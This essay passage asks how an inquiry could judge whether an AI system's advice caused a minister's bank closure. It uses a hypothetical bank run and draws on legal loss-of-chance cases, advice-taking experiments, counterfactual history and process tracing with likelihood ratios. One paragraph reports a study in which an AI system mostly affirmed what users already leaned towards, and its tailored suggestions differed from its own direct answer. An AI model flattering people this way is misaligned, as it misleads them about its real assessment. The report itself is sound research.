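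Better advice would have helped only if Allied Maples had then asked for protection and Gillow had agreed to give it. The court required Allied Maples to prove on the balance of probabilities that it would have asked, which it did, but to show only a real chance that Gillow would have agreed. A judge would then put a value on that chance. Lawyers call this a claim for loss of a chance.

The arithmetic is simple. Suppose bad advice cost a client a 40% chance of a gain worth £10 million. The court values the lost chance at

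$$0.4 \times £10\text{ million} = £4\text{ million}$$

The same client would get nothing under the ordinary standard of proof. CMS Law-Now's *Claim against professional for loss of a chance* (2000) reports a case in which the defendants had to pay 40 per cent of the loss.

The bank case shows what happens when a court combines the two links. Suppose the government sues the developer and argues that a sound system would have recommended capping withdrawals, a measure that had a 40% chance of ending the run and saving £10 million. Only the depositors' response is treated as a matter of chance, not the minister's.

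| Probability that the minister would have capped withdrawals | Award under the English rule | Both probabilities multiplied |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | £4 million | £2.4 million |
| 45% | nothing | £1.8 million |

The court treats the minister's 60% as certainty and the 45% as zero. That may be a sensible way to run a trial, but it makes the award a poor measure of how much the advice mattered.

It can also be unclear where a figure like 40% comes from. The three judges in *Allied Maples* took the same view of the law, but Lord Justice Millett thought there was no evidence of any real chance that Gillow would have agreed, because its answer would have depended on how strong it thought its bargaining position was, and nobody knew that. He added that a witness from Gillow saying "We might have yielded; we might not" would not amount to a 50% chance. The other two judges thought the chance could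 be inferred from the circumstances. For instance, both sides had intended the company to come free of old liabilities, and if the risk looked small in 1989, it must have looked small to Gillow too.

Millett's objection seems stronger for a bank run, where the third party is a crowd of depositors watching each other.

### A warning that might only have delayed things

Failing to warn someone of a risk can change their decision without increasing the risk. Carole Chester, a journalist with severe back pain, agreed to surgery by a neurosurgeon, Fari Afshar, who did not warn her of a 1–2% risk of serious nerve damage. He operated three days later, without negligence, and she woke up partially paralysed. With a proper warning, she would have postponed the operation and sought other opinions, but she did not claim that she would never have had it. The risk would have been the same on another day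 or with another surgeon.

In *Chester v. Afshar* (2004), the House of Lords decided in Chester's favour by three votes to two. Lord Hoffmann, dissenting, compared her argument to that of a gambler who loses at roulette and says he would have come back next week if someone had told him the odds. Lord Hoffmann thought she had to prove that she would have used the warning to avoid or reduce the risk.

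Two of the judges disagreed about whether her case passed the but-for test. Lord Hope thought it passed easily, since without the failure to warn she would not have had the operation that day. Lord Bingham thought it failed, because the timing had nothing to do with the injury. One could reply that a later operation would have gone well at least 98 times in 100, so the warning would probably have spared her the injury. But Lord Walker, who voted for her, thought this reasoning unfair to the surgeon, because it compares bad luck that has already happened with the small chance of its happening on another day.

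The majority openly made an exception. Lord Hope accepted that ordinary principles of causation could not support the patient's claim. But he argued that if she lost, the duty to warn would be useless to patients who would have found the decision hard and honestly could not say what they would have chosen. The ruling therefore settles who should pay, but is weak evidence about causation.

The same thing could happen with the AI system. Suppose it failed to mention a 2% risk that closing the banks would crash the payment system, which then crashed. If a warning would only have led the minister to close the banks a day later, at the same risk, the omission changed the decision but did not make a crash more likely. An investigator who has shown that advice changed a decision still needs to ask whether the change made the outcome more likely.

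### How far people move towards advice

Courts mostly want a yes or no answer about the first link. Psychologists and economists who study advice also measure how far it moves people, often with a ratio called the weight of advice:

$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{\text{final} - \text{initial}}{\text{advice} - \text{initial}}$$

Someone who ignores the advice scores 0 and someone who adopts it completely scores 1. Let's say the minister first favoured closing the banks for two days, the AI system recommended seven, and the order was for six. Then the weight is

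$$\frac{6 - 2}{7 - 2} = 0.8$$

To calculate this, we need to know that the minister favoured two days. A note written before the minister saw the recommendation is much better evidence of that than a later memory.

The ratio also misses some kinds of influence. If the minister had favoured seven days all along, the denominator would be zero and the weight undefined. Yet the recommendation might have turned a tentative preference into a firm one, or stopped the minister from giving in to bankers who wanted a shorter closure. The ratio works poorly, too, for a choice between closing the banks and leaving them open, since there is no option in between.

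Some people also overshoot the advice or move away from it, which gives scores above 1 or below 0. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) therefore limits all scores to the range from 0 to 1, and it excludes cases where the advice was close to the person's first forecast. With these adjustments, people gave a weight of 0.41 to a personal AI and 0.44 to a human expert. A pooled estimate in the same paper gives 0.55 for the personal AI, so the weight also depends on how it is calculated.

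Even a weight of 0.8 doesn't prove that the advice caused the shift. Between the first note and the final order, the minister may have talked to the governor or heard that another bank was about to fail. An experimenter can deal with this by choosing at random who gets which advice.

In *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked 400 employees in South Korea to divide a hypothetical pension among eleven investments. Each participant then saw an AI recommendation and could revise their choice. Some got a risky recommendation and others a cautious one, both written by 2024 models. About 37% of the difference between the two recommendations showed up in the final portfolios. Most participants (81%) changed their allocation, typically moving about halfway to the recommended one. Adding a short explanation to the recommendation made no detectable difference.

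In another experiment, AI advice had no detectable effect. Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, asked people how much of a possible £97 lottery prize they would give to a malaria charity. Participants first chatted with an AI system, chatted with another person, or got no advice. The average donation was £25.80 after AI advice, £28.30 after human advice and £30.40 with no advice, differences small enough to be due to chance.

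This may be because the AI system affirmed what the person was inclined to do in 87% of the logged conversations, compared with 47% for human advisers. When the researchers asked the same model directly how to divide the money, it gave the full £97 to charity all 20 times. In the conversations where it suggested an amount, the average was about £37. A system that adapts its advice to the person will often leave the decision unchanged, so the weight of advice will be low or undefined.

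Neither experiment resembles a finance minister with hours to decide during a panic and staff in the room. It would be a mistake to apply 0.37, or any other average from them, to the closure. They do show that people can hear AI advice and act on half of it or none of it, so knowing that the minister received a recommendation and then closed the banks isn't enough to establish the first link.

### Records of reliance

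What would be enough? An investigator would want as many of these as possible:

- a dated note of what the minister favoured before seeing the recommendation, and how firmly
- the full recommendation, with any warnings and alternatives, and a log of who opened it and when
- every draft of the closure order, with times
- the governor's advice, and any other news that reached the minister in between
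- minutes and messages from the meetings where people discussed the closure
- what the minister had done on other occasions when the system's advice conflicted with the minister's own view

A draft order for seven days written before the recommendation would be strong evidence that the AI system did not influence the decision, although the advice might still have kept the minister from backing out.

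The minister's past behaviour matters because courts use evidence of this kind. *Allied Maples* mentions a steel erector whose employer had broken its duty to provide safety belts. His widow lost her claim over his death because there was compelling evidence that he would not have worn one. A bank closure may be unique, but a minister who has used the system for two years might have accepted or rejected its advice dozens of times. So the sceptic's third premise, that a unique decision has no comparable cases, is weaker for the first link than for the second.

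Much of this depends on what the minister says, and people misreport their own reasons. A minister has a motive to claim the credit if the run ends and to blame the AI if it doesn't. Even an honest minister may be wrong. Maier and colleagues found that participants rated the AI system's advice as much more convincing than human advice, though it didn't detectably change what they gave. In the pension experiment, 27% of participants thought their original portfolio offered both a higher return and a lower risk than the recommended one, but this was true for about 3%. We should therefore be careful with findings like the one from Luettgau and colleagues, cited in *Tailored to you* (2026), in which people reported following AI advice on health, careers and relationships after 20-minute conversations.

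The objection is a good reason not to rely on the minister's testimony alone, and courts don't rely on such testimony alone. Perry said he would have claimed, but he lost because of his medical records and the photographs. Chester did not claim that she would never have had the surgery, although saying so would have made her case much easier, and the judge took this as a sign that she was truthful.

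Most of the records on the list don't require the minister to explain anything. A note saying "two days" and a later order for six show that the minister's position changed, whatever reason the minister later gives. Such notes can still mislead, because someone who expects an inquiry may write them with that in mind. A detailed match between the recommendation and the order is harder to fake. If the order exempted hospital payrolls, and only the AI system had suggested this, the exemption very probably came from the recommendation. That would show that the minister used the advice in writing the order, although the minister might have closed the banks without it.

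## How historians judge what would have happened otherwise

Even if the records show that the minister closed the banks because of the AI system's advice, someone still has to show that closing them ended the run. That depends on what thousands of frightened depositors would have done if the banks had stayed open, which no one can learn from a dated note.

Historians face the same difficulty whenever they say that a battle or an election changed what came after. Some think it is a waste of time to ask what would have happened otherwise. Others, along with political scientists, have developed ways to argue for a counterfactual about an event that happened only once. If their methods work, they count against the sceptic's second premise, that nobody can know what would have happened otherwise without comparable cases.

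### Weber and the battle of Marathon

In 490 BC a Greek army defeated the Persians at Marathon. The historian Eduard Meyer thought this small battle determined which of two futures Greece would have. If Persia had won, Greece might have developed a culture dominated by religion, because the Persians liked to govern through local religions. Since Persia lost, Athens built its fleet, and Greek drama and historical writing flourished.

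The sociologist Max Weber set out what a judgement like Meyer's involves in a 1905 essay, reprinted in *The Methodology of the Social Sciences*. The historian breaks the situation into parts, imagines one of them changed, and asks what would be expected to follow according to what Weber called "empirical rules". These are mostly rough rules about how people react in given situations. Historians get the facts about the situation from historical sources and the rules from our experience of other people and events.

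Weber called another outcome objectively possible if the facts and the rules together show that it could have come about. He distinguished this from saying "it's possible" out of ignorance, as someone might when asked whether a train has already passed. Meyer claimed to know that the beginnings of a religious culture already existed in the Greek mysteries and oracles, and that Persian rule would have encouraged them.

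Weber also used dice to explain how strongly some conditions favour an outcome. The way a player shakes the box affects which number comes up, but no rule connects a style of shaking with a number. A loaded die, however, favours one side whoever throws it. Similarly, conditions are an adequate cause of an outcome if they would lead to it in most of the circumstances that might have accompanied them. Weber spoke of chance causation when the main conditions did not favour the outcome in this way and some further event decided it.

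His example of the difference is the revolution of March 1848 in Berlin, which broke out after two shots in front of the castle. Meyer believed that any accident would have set it off. If so, social and political conditions were the adequate cause, and the shots affected the timing at most. But if someone could show that Berlin would probably have stayed calm without them, we would have to attribute the revolution to the shots. Meyer thought Bismarck's decision to go to war in 1866 was different, because German history would very probably have taken another course without it.

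Weber didn't think anyone could put numbers on these judgements or show that a Persian victory would necessarily have changed Greek culture. Meyer could say only that a change was to be expected.

We can ask Weber's question about the bank closure. Michigan's closure in 1933 spread the panic, while Roosevelt's, which came with an effective guarantee of deposits, was followed by calm. This suggests that closing the banks isn't an adequate cause of calm by itself, and depositors also need a reason to trust the banks when they reopen. In the invented case, the foreign loan may have given them that reason.

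### What makes a counterfactual plausible

Weber's method leaves a lot to the historian's judgement, so political scientists have tried to write down rules. Fearon (1991), in *Counterfactuals and Hypothesis Testing in Political Science*, urged researchers to state their counterfactuals openly and defend them. In 1996, Philip Tetlock and Aaron Belkin published a list of criteria that most later writers have adopted in some form. Levy (2015), in *Counterfactuals, Causal Inference, and Historical Analysis*, reviews and extends their list.

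A historian first has to say clearly what is supposed to change and what would have followed. "If Franz Ferdinand had not been assassinated in June 1914" could mean that the assassin missed, that he killed only the archduke's wife, or that nobody tried. Austria might have reacted differently to each. "There would have been no war" could mean no war between Austria and Serbia or no world war, either that summer or over the next several years. But too much detail is also a problem, because every added detail makes the story less likely.

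The imagined change should also alter as little other history as possible. Imagining that the assassination failed requires little change, because the plot came so close to failing that failure was the more likely result beforehand. A democratic Soviet Union in 1945 would require far more, because whatever had made it democratic would have changed much else. Fearon expects single policy decisions to be among the easier cases, since records often show that leaders considered several options. The minister not signing the closure order would be only a small change.

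The historian Niall Ferguson would count an option as open only if people at the time considered it and recorded it. Levy thinks this is too strict, because records get lost and people under repressive governments may be afraid to write things down. In Elman, Ferguson and Mueller (2017), *Forum on "Symposium on Counterfactual Analysis"*, Ferguson replies by asking how else we are supposed to find out. For the bank closure, both would accept a cap on withdrawals as an open option if minutes showed that the cabinet discussed it.

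A third requirement is that the connecting principles, the assumptions that lead from the imagined change to the result, must be consistent with the change itself. Fearon calls this "cotenability", a term he takes from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. The economic historian Robert Fogel broke this rule when he tried to work out how the American economy would have grown without railways. According to Levy, Fogel assumed that the car would have developed in their place, but the social theorist Jon Elster pointed out that anyone with the technology to build cars could also have built railways.

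Someone could make the same mistake about the bank run by arguing that the closure was unnecessary because the foreign loan on day three would have calmed depositors anyway. The lender may have agreed only because the banks were shut. If so, it would not have lent to a country whose banks were open and losing deposits by the hour.

The remaining criteria are that the story must fit the known facts and established theory, and that the theory must have consequences we can check in the real world. For example, if we assume that news of a large loan calms depositors, it should have calmed them in other panics too. Ferguson would drop the requirement to fit established theory because he thinks history has no well-established generalisations. Levy admits that international relations has very few, and accepts weaker ones that hold only under certain conditions.

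Levy also warns against long chains of events. If a story has five steps, and each has an 80% chance of happening given the ones before, the chance that the whole story happens is

$$0.8^5 \approx 0.33$$

A story can be convincing at every step and still probably be false. This is a good reason to ask what would have happened to the run that week rather than to the economy over the next ten years.

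Finally, a different decision or event might only have delayed the same outcome. In 1965 the Vietcong attacked an American base at Pleiku, and many people regard the attack as an important cause of American escalation in Vietnam. The national security adviser McGeorge Bundy remarked that "Pleikus are like streetcars", meaning that another would have come along soon. The political scientist Richard Ned Lebow argues that if Franz Ferdinand had lived, Russia's growing strength would have forced Germany into a defensive strategy by 1917 and made war much less likely. Levy makes the same kind of argument as Bundy in reply, saying that German leaders would have foreseen this and had a strong motive to fight before it happened. Similarly, a minister who refused to close the banks on Monday might have had to close them on Wednesday after another bank failed.

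### The officer who reported a false alarm

On 26 September 1983, Stanislav Petrov was on duty at a Soviet early-warning centre near Moscow when the satellite system indicated a missile launch from the United States, followed by four more. Petrov reported a false alarm because he reasoned that a real first strike would involve far more than five missiles, and he knew the system was new. He was right, and people often credit him with preventing a nuclear war.

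The minimal change is to put another officer on duty who reports the attack as real. But Petrov prevented a war only if that report would have led to a Soviet launch, and several checks could have stopped one. Ground radars could have scanned for missiles coming over the horizon and would have detected none. The warning would also have passed to more senior commanders, and the Soviet leadership would have had to order the launch.

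Russia's mission to the United Nations disputed the credit on these grounds in 2006, saying that neither country would consider using nuclear weapons on the evidence of a single system. But Bruce Blair, an American expert on nuclear command, thought relations had become so bad by 1983 that the whole Soviet system was geared to expect an attack and to retaliate very quickly.

The mission had an obvious interest in making Soviet procedures look safe, but the later checks were real. There is good reason to think Petrov stopped a false alarm from going further, but it's much harder to say how likely a launch would have been if he hadn't. If a mistaken report would have raised the chance of nuclear war that night to 1%, for example, then Petrov did an enormous amount of good, even though war probably wouldn't have happened if he had reported the alarm as real.

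This matters for AI advice too, because an official who rejects a wrong recommendation may be only one of several people who could have stopped it.

### Would President Gore have invaded Iraq?

Changing a few ballots in Florida would have made Al Gore the winner of the 2000 presidential election, but working out what he would then have done about Iraq is much harder.

The political scientist Frank Harvey argues in *Explaining the Iraq War* that Gore, as president, would probably have invaded Iraq too. This contradicts a common explanation of the 2003 invasion, which holds that it would not have happened without George W. Bush and his neoconservative advisers, who wanted to use American power to spread American values.

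Dawisha (2013), in *Ideology, Realpolitik, and US Foreign Policy*, sets out Harvey's evidence and finds it compelling. Gore had long been a foreign policy hawk. In April 2000 he said there could be no comprehensive peace while Saddam Hussein was in power, and in 2002 he said America should tackle global challenges "with others, if possible; alone if we must." His likely advisers held similar views. Intelligence agencies in several countries also believed Iraq had weapons of mass destruction, and UN inspectors had been gone since 1998.

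Saddam would have had the same fears and beliefs whoever was president. He had destroyed his weapons but would not confirm it, because he feared that Iran and Israel would attack if they thought Iraq was weak. He was also sure the Americans would never fight a ground war. Harvey concludes that Gore would have demanded new inspections, backed the demand with the threat of force, and ended up in the same war.

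In *Author's Response to H-Diplo*, Harvey (2012) quotes and answers several objections from Lebow's review of the book. Lebow objects that politicians often don't do what they say they would do. Harvey agrees, but says he found a great many statements supporting his view and almost none suggesting that Gore would have kept the peace. Lebow also asks whether a different war in Afghanistan would have changed the context. Harvey replies that quick success there would have let Gore turn to Iraq sooner, and that sending more troops to Afghanistan would have made almost no difference to Iraq policy. His conclusion may be that robust, but because he reaches it whatever happens in Afghanistan, it is unclear what could count against it.

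Lebow's best objection is that two of Harvey's assumptions are not cotenable, meaning that they can't both hold. Harvey replaces Bush with Gore but still counts public worry about Iraq among the pressures that Gore would have faced. Lebow thinks the Bush administration created much of this worry through its constant warnings. Harvey answers that Democrats and officials in three administrations had warned about Iraq's weapons, and that support for Bush rose sharply only when Bush began working through Congress and the UN, as Gore wanted.

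Saunders (2013) asks what kind of war Gore would have considered. Bush disliked nation-building and thought he could fight a limited war, whereas Gore thought America would have to rebuild Iraq afterwards, so he might have judged the war too difficult to start. A follow-up post on the same blog, Duck of Minerva (2013), adds that Democrats responding to a president who has put Iraq on the agenda are in a different position from Democrats who would have to put it there themselves.

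Harvey's evidence is strongest for the early steps. Gore probably would have pressed for inspections after the attacks of September 11, 2001. The evidence is weaker for the last step, from inspections to invasion, because we can't tell from speeches about the threat from Saddam whether Gore would have given the inspectors another six months. Harvey's argument fails if any one step fails. His evidence seems enough to conclude that a Gore presidency would not have guaranteed peace, which damages the claim that the neoconservatives were necessary for the war, but not enough to conclude that war under Gore was likely.

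Specialists still disagree despite this argument. Stieb (2023), in *Why Did the United States Invade Iraq*, reports that many scholars consider the neoconservatives essential to the invasion. Andrew Flibbert, for example, argues that an invasion would have made no sense without the link they supplied between Iraq and terrorism. Others think they merely provided a justification for a war fought for security or power.

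Even if Harvey is completely right, Bush's decision was an actual cause of the invasion. This would be a case of preemption, like that of the governor who would have recommended closing the banks if the AI system had not. Harvey's argument could show that the choice of president made little difference.

### Experts judging close calls

People with the same evidence often disagree about counterfactuals, and in systematic ways. In experiments that Tetlock and Lebow published in 2001, experts judged moments when history nearly took another turn, and their answers tended to follow the theories they already held. Someone who believes nuclear deterrence is reliable, for instance, has a reason to deny that the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 nearly ended in war.

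Experts' estimates also depend on how the question is asked. Experts gave the possible endings of the missile crisis a higher total probability when Tetlock and Lebow spelled them out. Suppose an expert thinks that on some day of the crisis there was an 80% chance of a peaceful end and a 20% chance of something worse. Asked separately about a naval clash, an invasion of Cuba and a nuclear war, she gives them 15%, 10% and 5%. These add up to 30%, so her probabilities now total 110%, although she has learned nothing new about the crisis.

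Spelling out alternatives can also help, since Levy reports that it partly corrects hindsight bias, the habit of seeing an outcome as more predictable once we know it happened. So if an inquiry into the bank closure asks experts to imagine five ways the run could have continued, it may reduce their hindsight bias but also make them overestimate the chance that the run would have continued. The inquiry should at least ask for the probability that the run would have ended anyway and check that the two probabilities add up to 100%. It should also choose experts who disagree about what causes bank runs.

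We can't tell from real history which experts are right, because nobody knows what would have happened otherwise. IARPA, an American intelligence research agency, tried to get around this with its FOCUS programme, which scored people's counterfactual forecasts in simulated worlds. The organisers can rerun a simulation with one thing changed and see what follows, so they can check whether a method of reasoning gives accurate answers. But a simulated world is simpler than a real country, so a good score there is only indirect evidence that someone can judge a real bank run.

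### Parlour games

Many historians have rejected counterfactuals. E. H. Carr dismissed them as "parlour games". As Levy summarises the complaint, the historian picks an arbitrary turning point, speculates about what would have followed, and reaches the conclusion that suits him. Even Goodman, who did not reject counterfactuals, agreed that nobody can test one directly.

Defenders of counterfactual history usually reply that historians make counterfactual claims whether they admit it or not. Saying that the assassination of Franz Ferdinand caused the First World War normally implies that without it the war would probably not have happened, or not in the same way. Weber noted that the historian Karl Hampe did this in his book *Conradin*. Hampe weighed what each possible result of a medieval battle would have led to, and then added that "history knows no possibilities."

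The reply shows that Carr can't consistently reject counterfactuals and still make most causal claims. Levy notes one exception, the claim only that an event was sufficient for an outcome, which leaves open what would have happened without the event. But the reply doesn't show that historians' counterfactuals are true, and perhaps historians should make fewer causal claims.

Researchers can often test parts of a counterfactual, which is a better answer to the charge that counterfactuals are untestable. Nobody can observe a Gore presidency in 2003, but researchers can check whether public support rose when Harvey says it did and whether Gore's advisers said what Harvey reports. If the loan argument assumes that the lender would have acted even with the banks open, researchers can look for the lender's messages from before the banks closed.

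Carr was right about the temptation, and anyone judging AI advice faces a related one. According to Elman and colleagues, the historian Francis Gavin worries that the method draws researchers towards accidents and individuals, because these are easy to imagine away, and makes them neglect deeper causes that are hard to change. An AI recommendation is very easy to imagine away, so an investigator might focus on it too much and overlook years of bad lending that had made the banks fragile.

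### Do we need comparable cases?

The sceptic's second premise treats comparable cases as the way to learn what would have happened otherwise. Fearon shows that drawing causal conclusions from such cases also requires an assumption about what would have happened otherwise. In a hypothetical group of 40 countries with bank runs, 20 closed their banks. The run ended within a week in 15 of those countries and in 10 of the other 20. To credit the closures with the difference, we have to assume that the first 20 countries would have done about as well as the others if they had kept their banks open.

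That assumption is itself a counterfactual, and it could easily be false. For example, governments might close banks only when they already have a loan on the way. Choosing at random which countries close their banks would solve this problem, apart from chance differences between the groups, but governments don't close banks at random. Without an experiment, we need some counterfactual judgement to decide whether the cases are comparable.

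Weber's empirical rules do come from other cases, as a sceptic can point out, but those cases don't have to resemble this one as a whole. For example, the claim that the run would have continued all week if the banks had stayed open has at least three parts, and each needs its own evidence.

| What has to be true | Where to look |
|---|---|
| Depositors were still withdrawing heavily just before the closure | The banks' own records |
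| People in a panic go on withdrawing until something reassures them | Other bank runs, including small ones |
| Nothing else would have reassured them that week | The lender's plans, and what else the government was ready to do |

None of this requires another country with the same panic, the same closure and the same loan. If "comparable cases" means cases that match the whole event, the second premise is false. If the phrase means only general knowledge drawn from experience, the second premise is true, but the third no longer supports the sceptic's conclusion, because even a unique closure involves depositors, lenders and ministers whose behaviour we know something about.

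The banks' records could make the first part of the claim nearly certain, while the third might remain a guess. Anyone who wants to credit the closure has to estimate how likely the whole claim is, and that can't be higher than the likelihood of its least likely part.

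## Process tracing: testing rival explanations inside one case

An investigator who breaks the bank closure into parts can weigh the evidence for each part using process tracing, a method from political science. It tests rival explanations of a single case with evidence from inside that case, such as a dated draft, a phone record or the minutes of a meeting. Here it can help the investigator judge whether the advice led to the closure and whether the closure ended the run.

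Ricks and Liu (2018), in *Process-Tracing Research Designs*, advise that before researchers collect any evidence, they write down the rival explanations, put the events on a timeline, and ask at each step what else could have happened and what would have followed. Researchers then know in advance what to expect if each explanation is right, which makes it harder to fit a story to whatever turns up.

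### Four tests

The political scientist Stephen Van Evera named four kinds of test, and *Understanding Process Tracing* (Collier, 2011) explains how passing or failing each one affects a hypothesis. For example, one hypothesis is that the minister closed the banks because of the AI system's advice, and a rival hypothesis is that the minister would have closed them anyway.

A *straw in the wind* is weak evidence that can't confirm or rule out a hypothesis. For example, the hypothesis would be slightly more plausible if the minister had followed most of the system's earlier advice, and slightly less plausible if the minister had usually ignored it.

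A hypothesis has to pass a *hoop test* to survive. If the advice persuaded the minister to sign the order, it must have reached the minister first. So if the minister signed at nine and the system produced its recommendation at ten, the hypothesis is false. Passing the test supports the hypothesis only weakly, because the advice would probably have arrived in time whether or not it changed anything.

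A *smoking gun* works the other way round. Suppose the minister wrote to a colleague an hour before signing, "I was going to keep the banks open until I read the AI's analysis." This would confirm the hypothesis and greatly weaken its rival. Without such a message, the hypothesis is only slightly weaker, since few ministers would stop to write one during a panic.

A *doubly decisive* test confirms one hypothesis and eliminates the others. Suppose the cabinet met the night before the recommendation arrived, and the minutes record its exact instructions to the minister. "Close the banks only if the system advises it" would confirm the hypothesis, and "close the banks on Monday whatever happens" would refute it. Such evidence is rare, and Ricks and Liu warn that most of what researchers gather will be straws in the wind.

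Mahoney (2012) points out in *The Logic of Process Tracing Tests in the Social Sciences* that some hoop tests are harder to pass than others. Almost any advice would pass the test of arriving in time. A harder test is whether the minister was still undecided, or opposed to closure, when the advice arrived. If most ministers have made up their minds by that stage of a panic, passing this test gives the hypothesis real support. Similarly, failing a smoking-gun test can matter if the evidence is usually easy to find. If ministers in this country nearly always record the advice that persuaded them, an order that doesn't mention the AI system counts heavily against the hypothesis.

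The same clue can also serve as different tests, depending on what the investigator already believes. Collier illustrates this with the Sherlock Holmes story "Silver Blaze", in which a racehorse trainer has died from a savage blow to the head and one of the suspects is a timid man. If the investigator believes that timid people never commit savage murders, the man fails a hoop test and is no longer a suspect. If the investigator believes that they rarely do, his timidity is a straw in the wind, which weakens the case against him but doesn't rule him out.

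### Likelihood ratios

Probabilities make the difference between the tests clearer. For any piece of evidence $E$, we ask how probable it is under one hypothesis, $H_1$, and how probable it is under the rival, $H_2$. The first number divided by the second is the likelihood ratio. Bayes' rule then tells us how far the evidence should move us:

$$\frac{P(H_1 \mid E)}{P(H_2 \mid E)} = \frac{P(H_1)}{P(H_2)} \times \frac{P(E \mid H_1)}{P(E \mid H_2)}$$

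The odds after seeing the evidence equal the odds before it times the likelihood ratio, so a ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged. The next table uses invented probabilities to show how each test would change the view of someone who starts out 50% confident that the advice made the difference.

| Evidence | Probability if the advice made the difference | Probability if it did not | Confidence if the evidence turns up | Confidence if it does not |
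|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind: the minister usually follows the system | 0.6 | 0.5 | 55% | 44% |
| Hoop: the advice arrived before the signing | 0.99 | 0.8 | 55% | 5% |
| Smoking gun: the message to a colleague | 0.1 | 0.002 | 98% | 47% |
| Doubly decisive: the cabinet told the minister to follow the system | 0.95 | 0.01 | 99% | 5% |

Weak evidence can add up. If five straws each double the odds that an explanation is right, together they multiply the odds by $2^5 = 32$, which raises a 50% probability to 97%. But this works only if the straws are independent. If five newspapers report that the AI system persuaded the minister, and all of them got the story from the same press officer, their reports count as one straw.

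### An early draft and a seven-day order

Suppose $H_1$ is that the minister closed the banks because of the AI system's advice and would otherwise have left them open. $H_2$ is that the minister would have closed them anyway. An investigator starts with even odds and then finds two pieces of evidence.

First, officials had drafted a closure order the day before the system gave its advice. Ministries sometimes draft orders they never use, so this could have happened under $H_1$, but it is much more likely under $H_2$. The investigator puts the probability at 0.1 under $H_1$ and 0.6 under $H_2$.

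Second, the early draft closed the banks for four days, while the order that the minister signed closed them for seven, an unusual figure that the system had recommended. The rest of the text is the same. A minister whom the system had persuaded might well adopt its figure, so the investigator gives this a probability of 0.5 under $H_1$. A minister who was going to close the banks anyway might also borrow the figure, and the investigator puts that at 0.2. (These two numbers should already allow for the existence of the early draft, because the two pieces of evidence may be connected.)

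The odds are now

$$\frac{0.5}{0.5} \times \frac{0.1}{0.6} \times \frac{0.5}{0.2} \approx 0.42$$

which makes the probability of $H_1$ about 0.29. The investigator should think that the closure would probably have come anyway.

But a colleague who knows the ministry says its officials almost never take figures from outside advice, so the 0.2 should be 0.05. That change raises the odds to about 1.67 and the probability of $H_1$ to about 0.63, so the two investigators reach opposite verdicts from the same documents.

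The conclusion reverses when the disputed probability crosses 0.083, or one in twelve. It is hard to tell whether a minister in this position would borrow the figure one time in five or one time in fifteen. The starting odds matter as well. Someone who began 80% confident in $H_1$ would also end at about 0.63, even with the original 0.2.

The example also shows that a detail of a decision can be strong evidence of where that detail came from but weaker evidence of what caused the decision. Suppose a ministry choosing without the AI system would pick seven days only one time in 25. The match then has a likelihood ratio of 25 for the claim that the figure came from the system. The ratio is only 2.5 for the claim that the closure itself depended on the system, because a minister who had already decided to close the banks still had to choose a number of days and could have taken it from the system.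 A developer who wants credit for ending the run could easily present evidence for the first claim as if it supported the second equally well.

### Why the United States did not use nuclear weapons

The United States dropped two atomic bombs on Japan in 1945 and has not used a nuclear weapon in war since. The usual explanation is deterrence, the fear that an enemy would strike back. Tannenwald (1999), in *The Nuclear Taboo*, argues that this explanation is incomplete, and that a moral prohibition against using nuclear weapons also held American leaders back.

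She tested this on four wars against enemies that had no nuclear weapons, which largely rules out deterrence as an explanation: Japan in 1945, Korea, Vietnam and the Gulf War of 1991. The remaining rival was a materialist explanation, such as a shortage of bombs, a lack of good targets or the risk of a wider war. If material factors were the full explanation, leaders should have discussed the bomb's military usefulness and practical drawbacks and never mentioned a taboo. If there was a taboo, some of them should have referred to it as an obstacle, or said that using the bomb was simply wrong. She then went through declassified records, memoirs and interviews to see what they had said.

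She found that no taboo existed in 1945. Most generals and politicians saw the atomic bomb as an extension of the bombing that had already flattened cities in Europe and Japan.

The records from the Korean War, which began five years later, look different. The Joint Chiefs of Staff gave military reasons against using the bomb, such as a small stockpile and few useful targets. But a State Department official also warned that world opinion would react very differently to an atomic attack than to a conventional one, even if the military results were the same. In 1953, President Eisenhower and his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, agreed in a private meeting that the "tabu" on atomic weapons had to be destroyed. In May the National Security Council approved a plan that included atomic attacks on China if peace talks failed, and a few weeks later the Chinese accepted terms.

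In Vietnam, the United States accepted defeat by a country without nuclear weapons, although it had plenty of warheads and suitable targets. Some leaders feared a wider war with China. But Samuel Cohen, a weapons physicist, recalled describing to State Department planners a weapon whose nuclear explosion would have only conventional effects on the target. They all opposed it, as well as a version in which the explosion would take place in the United States. President Nixon seems to have had few moral objections of his own, but in 1969 he cancelled a plan for a massive attack on North Vietnam, possibly including nuclear weapons, after huge public protests.

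By 1991 American leaders hardly considered using nuclear weapons. President Bush decided before the fighting began that he would not use them even if Iraq attacked with chemical weapons.

Tannenwald concludes that the taboo is essential to explaining restraint, though not its only cause, and that without the taboo the United States would probably have used nuclear weapons at some point in the Cold War. The first claim seems well supported. The purely materialist explanation fails a hoop test, because leaders kept talking about a taboo. Cohen's story is close to a smoking gun, if his memory is right, because his audience objected to a nuclear explosion, even one that would do no nuclear damage on the battlefield.

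The evidence for what would have happened without the taboo is weaker. It doesn't rule out that the military reasons would have been enough on their own, and she grants that the Chinese decision to settle partly explains the restraint in Korea. As with the seven-day order, it is easier to show that something influenced people's thinking than that it changed what they did.

### Witnesses with a motive to mislead

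Some critics would reject even the first part. Collier's *Teaching Process Tracing* (2011) quotes the political scientist Nathaniel Beck, who says that policy-makers "sometimes … tell stories we like", and that studying what they said is different from studying why the weapons went unused. Beck thinks it is impossible to study why, apparently because the outcome was the same in Korea, Vietnam and the Gulf, which leaves nothing to compare.

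Collier disagrees and points to the people who disliked the taboo. Eisenhower and Dulles had no obvious reason to invent an obstacle to their own policy. Tannenwald points out that Eisenhower was talking in private to his own advisers, which makes it unlikely that he was talking tough to frighten the enemy. Beck's worry about comparison also seems misplaced, because process tracing gets its evidence from inside each case and does not need cases with different outcomes.

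Beck is right that testimony can be worthless, though. Nixon said in 1985 that on four occasions as president he had considered using nuclear weapons. His national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, denied that the government had considered using them in any concrete crisis. But according to Nixon's chief of staff, Kissinger himself had lobbied for nuclear options in 1969.

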